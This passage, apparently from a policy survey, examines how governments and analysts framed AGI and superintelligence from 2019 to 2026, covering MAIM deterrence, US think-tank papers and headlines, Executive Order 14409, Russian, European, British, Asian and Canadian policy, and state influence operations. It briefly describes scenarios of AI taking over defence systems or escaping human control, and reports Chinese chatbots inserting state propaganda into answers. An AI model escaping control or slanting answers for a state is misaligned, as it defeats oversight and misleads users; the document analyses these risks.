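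Delaney also notes that even a superintelligence would find it hard to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. This weakens the first step of MAIM, because a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would have less reason to fear domination. It would then have less reason to risk a war by bombing data centres.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage from AI. It argues that there is no single threshold to cross and that competitors will copy whatever the leader does. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, had narrowed to two or three. MAIM's defenders would answer that an intelligence explosion could make even a two-month lead permanent, which is why they worry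 most about AI that does AI research by itself. The disagreement is partly about whether such an explosion is possible, which a theory of deterrence can't settle.

One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* welcomed its candour about attacks on data centres but disliked how it often presented what its supporters wanted as "inevitable to happen", which looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

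### Zweibelson's three tribes

Some American military writing on AGI was much more dramatic. Zweibelson opened his February 2026 essay with a story in which an American AGI takes over homeland defence in 2030. China's AGI sees a threat and responds within 12 hours, and the two systems destroy so much technology that humanity falls back to the seventeenth century. He then sorted opinion about AI into three "tribes":

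- Boomers think that AI will hit a limit and remain a useful tool that people control. Zweibelson considers them to be in denial.
- Doomers expect a catastrophe, either because an authoritarian state gets AGI first or because AGI turns on everyone.
- Groomers believe that nobody can stop AGI but that careful preparation could lead to almost unlimited prosperity. Zweibelson puts the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI near this group.

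The names combine two separate questions, how capable AI will become and whether people will be able to control it. Someone who thinks AGI is close and controllable, and is mainly worried about a war over it, doesn't fit into any of the tribes. Zweibelson also overstates the number of doomers. He cites a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013 as finding that one in three believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity, but the respondents actually put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

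Zweibelson writes that a country close to AGI might be vulnerable only in the short period before it can use what it has built, so a rival might see a nuclear attack as its last chance. He says AGI could be the only emerging threat that "could justify nuclear first strike for some societies and groups". He is predicting how frightened governments might act, not recommending an attack, and he calls such possibilities horrific.

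Zweibelson recommends sanctions, controls on chip exports, tighter secrecy and critical infrastructure on American soil, so that the United States reaches AGI one or two years before China. But if his prediction about how losing states behave is right, such a lead might provoke them.

Marine Corps University Press published this as one scholar's argument for officers to consider. It is not American military doctrine, and no commander has to act on it.

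### Stokes's options and the headlines

In August 2026 one Washington think tank, CNAS, did discuss how the United States might stop China. Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House, wrote its paper, *Superpowers and AGI*. He examined what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting that it would arrive. He considered four situations: both countries are still pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, or both do.

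Stokes made nine recommendations. One was to run an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Another was to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China developed it first. The rest covered subjects such as talks with China, tracking progress towards AGI and programmes to help people through the social disruption, and none of the nine recommended bombing.

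Stokes examines several options for a country about to fall behind, including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes considered strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to an article on a French technology site, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. At an online event on 3 September, he went further than the recommendations and said that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He asked the government to study strikes seriously, including strikes before China had AGI, but did not advise it to carry them out.

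The headlines lost some or all of that distinction:

- The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was fair, as long as readers noticed the word "consider".
- Wilkins's headline had Stokes saying it was "time to consider" strikes, which dropped the condition that China be close to AGI. The article also reported that Stokes assumed AGI was inevitable, although he had only supposed it for the sake of argument.
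- Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned the option into an instruction and attributed it to Stokes.
- The Chinese portal china.com ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

William Hartung, an American arms analyst, had used almost the same words as the Chinese headline when he called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might use them later. In Taiwan, SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* reported that Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, had threatened missile attacks on the American mainland in return. A think tank can't order strikes, but a Chinese analyst who saw only the headlines might well have raised their estimate of the chance of an American attack, as in the invented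 first-strike example.

Data centres are realistic targets, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But China has nuclear weapons, and bombs would not destroy what Chinese engineers had learned. Stokes himself doubted that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate, which makes it harder to justify a war over who builds it first. Talks had also become more promising since May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions.

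### Order 14409 and the cybersecurity view

The administration's own response to more capable AI, Executive Order 14409, was far less dramatic. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". He described advanced AI as a source of national strength that also raised "new national security considerations", and most of his instructions dealt with hacking.

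Trump gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian government networks. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to defensive tools, including, in some cases, the most advanced AI models. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

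The order also created a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. This is a much more practical standard than Section 1535's, because it depends on how well a model can hack rather than on whether it matches the human mind.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using that part of the order to create any compulsory licence for new models. In terms of securitization theory, he named a threat but chose fairly ordinary remedies for it.

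Order 14409 addresses Mitre's wonder weapon problem defensively, since an enemy can't use flaws that someone has already repaired. It does little about the other four problems. But it bound federal agencies and set deadlines of a month or two, so it is better evidence of what worried the administration in mid-2026 than any essay on superintelligence.

### Whether predictions of securitization come true by themselves

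A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* to its underlying assumption that national security agencies were bound to take charge of AI. Many people in AI policy were writing as if this were true. Leicht thought it was far from certain, and that saying it often enough could make it happen. Leicht uses "securitisation" for any shift of AI, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to the security agencies, a looser meaning than the founders of securitisation theory gave the word.

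In early 2025 there was good evidence that the US government was not taking over AI development. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, and many of Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out.

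Many people predicted the opposite. Some of them may have been right, as Leicht admits, but several groups also had something to gain from the prediction. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Companies that sell AI to the military could win contracts and please their investors. Safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary commercial product.

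Once influential people make the prediction, others rewrite their proposals in the language of security so as not to be left out, and money and attention follow. Eventually the agencies do take a larger role, without a proper debate about whether they should. Leicht feared that secrecy would then shut out independent experts and voters, that rivalry would become more dangerous, and that the change would be very hard to reverse.

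Some events fit this account well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas had already spread among American officials after ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas supported restricting China's access to chips to slow it down. In July 2025, the next administration's Pentagon gave four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Leicht's point about advocates also holds up. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists the Pentagon's steering committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

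But the White House didn't adopt the prophets' vocabulary. The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission fact sheet are about industry and science, and neither depends on AGI. Order 14409 did give the National Security Agency a real part in assessing new models, which is securitisation in Leicht's sense. But its contents suggest that officials were reacting to models that could already find software flaws, which would have given them reason to act even if nobody had predicted a takeover. The steering committee is also easier to undo than Leicht's argument would suggest, because Congress wrote into the law that it expires at the end of 2027.

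It is hard to prove that the predictions were self-fulfilling, because nobody can observe what Washington would have done without them. Senator Rounds introduced his bill eight months after the 2024 commission called for a race to AGI and four months after Mitre's testimony, which is the order Leicht would expect. But AI was also improving quickly during those months, and legislators could see that for themselves. The predictions probably do more to explain why Congress put the term AGI into a defence law than why the National Security Agency began testing models.

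## Russia, Europe and other states, 2019 to 2026

Most governments have no realistic chance of building AGI first, so they have less reason than Washington to talk about winning. Since 2019 their leaders have mainly described advanced AI as a race, a source of dependence on other countries, or a shared danger. Leaders who see a race ask for money and speed. Those who fear dependence ask for domestic models, chips and data centres, which don't have to be the world's best. Those who see a shared danger ask for rules that also bind the leading countries. Many leaders combine these descriptions, sometimes in one speech.

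### Russia's research goal of "strong" AI

Russia put AGI into a presidential decree six years before the US Congress put it into a defence law. Putin's decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) approved a national strategy that runs to 2030. The strategy distinguishes "weak" AI, which solves only specialised problems, from "strong" AI, which can think, communicate, handle many kinds of problem and adjust to new circumstances "like a person". The Russian term literally means "universal" AI and could have been as ambiguous as the Chinese one, but the comparison with a person makes its meaning clear.

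Russia's planners wanted basic research to aim at creating strong AI. They listed three priorities: modeling how biological systems such as bee swarms and ant hills make decisions, building systems that teach themselves and adapt to new goals, and building systems that break difficult tasks into parts without help. They intended state support to secure Russia's leadership in these techniques.

This is a clearer written commitment to AGI than anything in China's five-year plan, but it required very little in practice. The planners called strong AI a complex problem, warned that solving it might have harmful social consequences and set no date for it. They planned to fund the work mainly through existing research programmes. They would judge success in 2024 by whether Russian scientists had more citations, more registered inventions and more products in use, all of which a ministry could have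 achieved without getting any closer to human-level AI.

The strategy's competitive language is also uneven. It says Russia has "considerable potential for becoming an international leader" and cites the country's victories in school mathematics Olympiads as evidence. Elsewhere it aims only to enter "the group of world leaders", which doesn't require overtaking any other country. Its planners were more worried about exclusion, because they thought the few leaders of the global market were putting up barriers to keep others out. In response, the strategy calls for "technological sovereignty", which it defines as enough self-sufficiency in AI, achieved partly by using mostly domestic technology.

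The strategy called for Russia to have processors as fast and efficient as any in the world by 2024. This was the first part of the strategy to run into trouble. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its chip designers lost access to the Taiwanese factories that had been making their processors.

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, with about 40 pages of changes. According to TASS, the state news agency, one addition attributed new difficulties partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries". DataGuidance's *Russia* notes that the decree also added definitions of strong AI and of large generative models. The headline targets, however, were about spreading the use of AI through the economy. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* lists two for 2030: AI should add about 11.2 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022,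 and up to 95% of economic sectors should be ready to use it.

### Putin revises his best-known remark

On 26 November 2026 Putin revised his 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. He told AI Journey, an annual conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, that the situation had changed fundamentally since then. Having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development, he said, according to Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. The business outlet RBC (2026) made the revision its headline and wrote that, in Putin's new view, superiority also requires people and autonomous systems to work together.

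This conclusion is convenient for the president of a country that has fallen behind, but it may be correct, and it resembles what some Western analysts say about the importance of diffusion. The state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Putin also said AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy", because AI agents could now plan their own work and correct their own mistakes. He expected them to replace mid-level staff as well as junior ones, and welcomed this as a remedy for Russia's shortage of workers.

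Most of Putin's warnings were about foreign control. He said Russia must not end up in a position where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working" (quoted in Kommersant, 2026). He considered it just as dangerous that they might secretly use the software for their own purposes. The first fear comes from experience. Many Western suppliers left after 2022, and Putin said this put businesses in a difficult situation.

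Putin also feared foreign influence on how Russians think, arguing that a model trained on foreign values quietly spreads them to millions of people and shapes their thinking. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that models could learn Russian values. According to the state broadcaster RT, he demanded that Russia itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. He called this a question of sovereignty over thoughts and values as well as technology. Models can certainly influence their users, but a government that supervises what domestic models learn gains the same influence it fears from foreign ones.

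Putin proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and said that phone users should be able to choose Russian models on every mobile operating system. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) describes the aim as bringing AI to all areas of the economy and of people's lives. Putin still referred to a technological race between countries, which he said electricity shortages were making harder, and he called for more nuclear power stations. But he also spoke of AI as an investment rather than a contest for control of the world, reminding the banks that would pay for AI projects that nobody could guarantee a profit.

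The speech has less authority than a decree, but some institutions already exist to act on it. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission to coordinate AI policy among ministries, regions and the central bank, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the most senior European official to have predicted human-like AI. She did so on 20 May 2025, while arguing that the next long-term EU budget should be more flexible (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She complained that officials had fixed 90% of the current budget in advance, and that when they negotiated it, they had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next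 year," she said.

Campaigners asked the Commission for the evidence. After a long process, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that benefit when governments expect rapid progress in AI.

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and later more than 200. The signatories called the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They argued that von der Leyen was damaging Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating the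 predictions without independent checks, and that she was feeding a financial bubble.

The Commission replied, in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year. It said only that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That position is sensible, but it differs from what von der Leyen said, because she gave 2026 as the date for AI that reasons like a person. Her argument for a flexible budget didn't need a date, since uncertainty about what AI will do is reason enough for flexibility.

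The critics were right that a public body should base a forecast on better evidence than statements from three sellers, such as a survey of researchers or independent tests of what models can do. Their case that the forecast itself was baseless was weaker, because AI has since advanced quickly enough that the forecast looks more plausible than its sources justified at the time. "Approach human reasoning" is also so vague that both sides could claim to have been right.

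Two of the campaigners, Shrishak and Birhane, thought the problem went beyond one speech. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the Commission's plan for making Europe an "AI continent", in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence and endorsed Huang in a speech about Europe's digital sovereignty.

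Sovereignty is the main theme of European AI policy. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, von der Leyen said in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2025 that Europe's independence depended on having its own AI. A Council of the EU document on AI in science uses the same phrase as Russia's strategy, "technological sovereignty". Europe's situation is very different, since it can still buy American chips and models while Russia has to get around sanctions. But Europe does depend on American companies. Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and that its AI tool for staff relies on those contracts.

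European leaders want to depend less on American AI companies, so their reliance in this case on forecasts from those companies' executives is rather awkward.

### Britain moves from safety to security

Before it hosted the Bletchley summit, the British government promised in its 2021 National AI Strategy to take seriously the long-term risk of an AGI that was not aligned with human aims. After the summit, the AI Safety Institute became the government's main body for studying such risks.

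In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

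Changing "safety" to "security" in the British institute's name moved attention from unintended harm towards criminals and hostile states. It also made the institute easier to explain to the Trump administration, which removed "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025. The British institute's work changed less. Its researchers continued to test advanced models and study how people might lose control of them, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend.

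The strongest recent language has come from politicians and diplomats. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that superintelligence was on the horizon. That December, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Military planners have been more practical. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network connecting sensors, commanders and weapons to help forces find and hit targets faster. The network requires the kind of AI that armies already use, and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

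### India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Indian leaders mostly talk about who will have access to AI. Narendra Modi, who chaired the February 2025 Paris summit with President Macron, acknowledged there that some people feared machines more intelligent than humans. He answered that only humans held the key to their shared future, and spent more time on jobs, open systems and the needs of poorer countries. His government pays for part of the computing power that Indian start-ups and researchers use, and has backed models for India's many languages. These policies aim to make India less dependent on foreign AI, and they don't require it to have the world's best model.

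South Korean leaders use all three descriptions. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal that implies a race with more than one winner. His government is also funding "sovereign" models by Korean companies to reduce dependence on foreign ones. At the Security Council, Lee borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which may grow up to eat its owner, and said the outcome would depend on how people raised it. South Korea makes many of the memory chips used for AI, so Lee can talk about joining the top AI powers with more confidence than most leaders can.

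The United Arab Emirates has chosen to make itself valuable to a leader in AI, the United States. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, it announced a plan for an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing power. The UAE supplies land, energy and money, and the United States supplies the chips and decides whether to license their export. Emirati officials describe this as a partnership, but Putin would probably call it dependence on a foreign power that can cut off access. The UAE is betting that Washington will be reluctant to do so if American companies also need the campus.

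### Several descriptions in one room

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. The secretary-general, António Guterres, described AI as a shared danger, supported a new UN body for it and asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that kill without human control. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the members that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone. China's ambassador said people must be able to control AI, and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. The Emirati representative warned against overregulation.

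At the third major debate, in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. This was a harder position than in 2023, when the American representative talked mainly about preventing governments from using AI for censorship and repression. Lee told his story of the tiger cub and Lammy gave his warning about superintelligence at the same 2025 meeting.

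The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, which in principle makes it the ideal audience for a claim that AI is a security threat. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so such a claim has no practical effect there unless the two leading AI powers both accept it. None of the Council's debates on AI led to a binding decision. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but gave neither the power to stop anyone from building AI systems.

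### Canada plans for five futures

On 26 March 2025, Canadian officials tried to plan for AGI without first deciding whether it was coming. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day of discussions in Ottawa with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers built the exercise from three uncertainties:

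- How capable AI will be by 2030, with five possibilities that run from a stall to superintelligence.
- Whether people will be able to control it.
- Whether the most advanced systems will belong to many developers, a few or only one.

Together these give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures. The organisers chose five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little better than in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
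| Precarious precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
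| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody controls | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

In none of the scenarios does AI stay at the human level. The organisers thought AGI would be a brief stage, because its owner could immediately run many copies at high speed and so move on to superintelligence. This assumes something close to an intelligence explosion. They also thought it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built soon, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers hope for that outcome.

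The exercise is useful for comparing responses, but it can't show which future is likely, and the organisers deliberately favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. Better cyber defences help in several of the scenarios. Winning a race helps much less, because in the third scenario two winners may go to war, in the fourth everybody else has reason to fear the single winner, and in the fifth the winner loses control. For Canada, which doesn't expect to win, domestic AI would reduce dependence in the first two scenarios but offer little protection in the last three.

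Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan. That argument, like Mitre's testimony, supports contingency planning. They go much further by recommending that nobody develop AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. This would require the United States and China to agree. It would also delay any benefits of AGI, so the case for it depends on how dangerous AGI would be as well as how likely it is to arrive.

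Other Canadians have made similar arguments. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* answers the objection that Canada will never build AGI by arguing that this is exactly why it should try to shape the rules while it can. The event page for *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks* proposes that Canada help lead a coalition of "willing middle powers". In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI*, presenting them as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

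The Network for Strategic Analysis's summary of the Ottawa exercise is less cautious than the original text. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote that governments must prepare for a range of futures, "including the possibility" of AGI or superintelligence within five years, and that their text did not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. According to the summary, the exercise concluded that governments "must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years", which a reader could easily take as the Canadian government's forecast.

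## State media and the competition over information, 2025 to September 2026

Governments compete over information by using AI to influence people, for instance by running fake accounts, and by trying to shape how people see AI itself: who is ahead, what is dangerous and whose rules are fair. Judging an influence campaign requires knowing how many people it reached and persuaded. When judging how a state describes AI, it helps to compare what its outlets tell readers at home and abroad.

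### What armies expect AI to add

Chinese military theorists treat the mind as a domain of warfare, alongside the physical and information domains. They call campaigns in this domain "cognitive domain operations". These operations take place in peacetime as well as war, and build on an older Chinese doctrine of "three warfares", which covers public opinion, psychology and law. Ideally, enemy leaders make the decision the People's Liberation Army wants while believing it was their own.

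In a campaign like this, planners choose an audience, find out what it fears or resents, write messages, deliver them through accounts or outlets the audience trusts, and study the reaction before writing more. People working by hand could do this well for only a few audiences. The *PLA Daily* writers whom Takagi studied expected AI to tailor disinformation and deepfakes to many more, and Rong and Hu thought AGI could weaken an enemy's will to fight. A capable enough system could hold a separate conversation with each target for months and learn what works on that person.

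NATO's planners use the term "cognitive warfare" for much the same thing. In public they mostly discuss defence, such as spotting campaigns early and making citizens harder to mislead.

Chinese officials also describe their country as the victim. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes, AI-generated articles and automated commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. In the text carried by the Chinese financial portal JRJ, Chen called this "cognitive war" against China. PLA writers had hoped to use largely the same techniques on others. Chen's category also includes "harmful information" and anything that stirs up hostility, so an official could count accurate criticism of the Communist Party as an attack.

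### How far influence operations reach

Most of the influence operations that researchers have documented reached few people. In 2022 Stanford University and the analysis company Graphika examined a network of fake accounts promoting American interests abroad, which Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. Most of the posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had over 1,000 followers. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its models. It rated none of them above two on a scale of impact from one to six.

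AI-written propaganda can still persuade people who read it. In an experiment published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested propaganda on more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda and 44% of those who read versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Making posts cheaper to write may not be enough for a propaganda campaign to change many more minds. Suppose that fake accounts run by Sudland, an imaginary country, publish 10,000 posts, each post reaches five real people, and one reader in a thousand changes their mind. The campaign has changed 50 minds. If AI lets Sudland publish 100,000 posts for the same money, the total rises to 500, but only if each post still reaches five people. Posts would probably reach fewer people on average, because people have limited time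 and platforms delete fake accounts.

The evidence on reach covers only the operations researchers have caught, and the most effective ones may have gone unnoticed. It also comes from years when AI could write a post but could hardly keep a believable account running by itself for months. It is a good reason to doubt claims of past success, but a much weaker guide to what AI agents can do in 2026.

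People come to chatbots with questions, so a chatbot already has an audience. In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Estonia, a NATO member, calls DeepSeek's chatbot one of the tools China uses to spread a self-serving view of the world. The agency found that the chatbot's answers about Estonia's security left out key information and inserted Chinese propaganda.

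Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, reached a similar conclusion in *Controlling information in the age of AI* after questioning DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots, Qwen and Ernie. Answers about China's detention camps used the government's term, "vocational training centres", and Ernie's answer dismissed investigations of the camps as rumours. When the group asked about its own press-freedom index, which ranked China third from last in 2025, DeepSeek's reply apologised for lacking the necessary training. Ernie described the group as a Western political instrument.

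These tests are good evidence that the chatbots' answers are biased, but they don't measure how many users ask such questions or believe the answers. Putin later expressed the same worry as Estonia, but about foreign models in Russia, so governments on both sides of the war in Ukraine now see other countries' chatbots as a danger to how their citizens think.

### The DeepSeek episode of January 2025

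On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download and use it for free. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of the whole project.

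The Chinese government quickly associated itself with DeepSeek. On the day of the release, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, which state television showed. Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media then promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI, according to a Graphika analysis reported by Taipei Times (2025). They posted on X, Facebook and Instagram for foreigners and on Weibo and Toutiao for Chinese readers. Inside China, people celebrated DeepSeek as proof that the country was defeating American export controls.

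Graphika found that discussion of DeepSeek on X rose only slightly just after the release, then began a much larger rise on Friday 24 January that continued over the weekend. By Monday, DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors sold American technology shares that day, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

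President Trump told Republican members of Congress that evening that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but added that cheaper methods could be good for American companies. The next day David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The accusation was unproven. Within two weeks, members of Congress had proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. Other governments worried more about personal data. Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and regulators in Ireland, France and South Korea said they would question the company.

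Jack Stubbs, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, said the episode showed how quickly China can mobilise people to spread stories that it is overtaking the United States. Graphika described the participants as a mix of state, state-linked and merely pro-China accounts. It also found a YouTube video from a channel resembling those in Shadow Play, a coordinated campaign of at least 30 channels that Australian researchers exposed in 2023.

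Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, tried to measure how much of the excitement about DeepSeek was artificial. Between 21 January and 4 February it examined 41,864 social-media profiles discussing DeepSeek and judged 3,388 of them, about 8%, to be fake. Most of the fake profiles were on X, where they accounted for 15% of engagement. Cyabra said this was double the usual rate and concluded that the fake profiles were a coordinated network.

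The other 92% or so of the profiles looked real, and the fake ones did not necessarily belong to a government. Cyabra also thought it significant that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024, but most of that year was too early for anyone to be preparing for R1. Graphika and Cyabra both sell this kind of monitoring, so they benefit commercially when campaigns look large.

State promotion probably contributed little to DeepSeek's fame. People could try the model within minutes, and investors had a reason to sell that was unrelated to propaganda, because companies might need fewer chips if good AI was so cheap to train. Specialists were also paying attention independently. *Mapping online attention to DeepSeek* (2026) counted online mentions of research papers about DeepSeek and found that the three most popular, including one from December 2024, each had at least 1,000.

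Chinese diplomats and American politicians told the public much the same thing about DeepSeek, that it showed China had caught up. The diplomats wanted foreigners to see this, and American politicians who wanted more investment or tighter controls could use it to argue for them.

### Caution and sharing for foreign readers

In 2026 Chinese outlets began to discuss superintelligence by name, though mostly through outside contributors. In February, China Daily, an English-language newspaper written largely for foreigners, published *Superintelligence development* (2026). The article contains excerpts from an interview that Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to Peng Fei, a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. An open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence prompted the interview.

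Zeng regards AGI as a tool but thinks a superintelligence would resemble a living thing. Small differences between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, because its abilities would amplify them. Today's main method of teaching AI human values has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to favour the ones they prefer, but Zeng doubts this would still work for a superintelligence. Zeng hopes a superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, and would rather slow development than risk an irreversible mistake.

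Zeng assumes that superintelligence would become conscious, but this assumption is unnecessary because a system without consciousness could also pursue the wrong goal very effectively. The interview is stronger on politics. Zeng says that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody would take international cooperation. Countries with advanced AI therefore have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Zeng's standard applies to China as much as to the United States, since both have advanced AI.

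China Daily ran Zeng's interview under an editor's note saying that the views were not necessarily its own. The interview shows that a state newspaper could print a call for caution, but it doesn't show that the government intended to slow down. A month later, China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) presented the views of Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, with the same notice. The headline was as serious as the one on Zeng's interview, but the excerpts begin with companion robots and the growth of the "smart economy".

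Alex Lamb takes a more competitive line in *Superintelligence for all* (2026), an English-language opinion piece in China Daily's global edition. It was published on 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Lamb argues that AI systems can now help to train better AI, and that this cycle could turn small early advantages into decisive leads. The American commissioners who called for a race to AGI in 2024 relied on the same assumption, but Lamb draws the opposite conclusion, that countries should share models so that nobody gains a monopoly.

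The piece, aimed at poorer countries, warns that American restrictions on chips and models could leave places such as India and the Philippines as permanent "consumers" of AI, with no control over their own data. Lamb slightly exaggerates the history by dating American limits on advanced AI chips to 2019, although the main controls came in October 2022.

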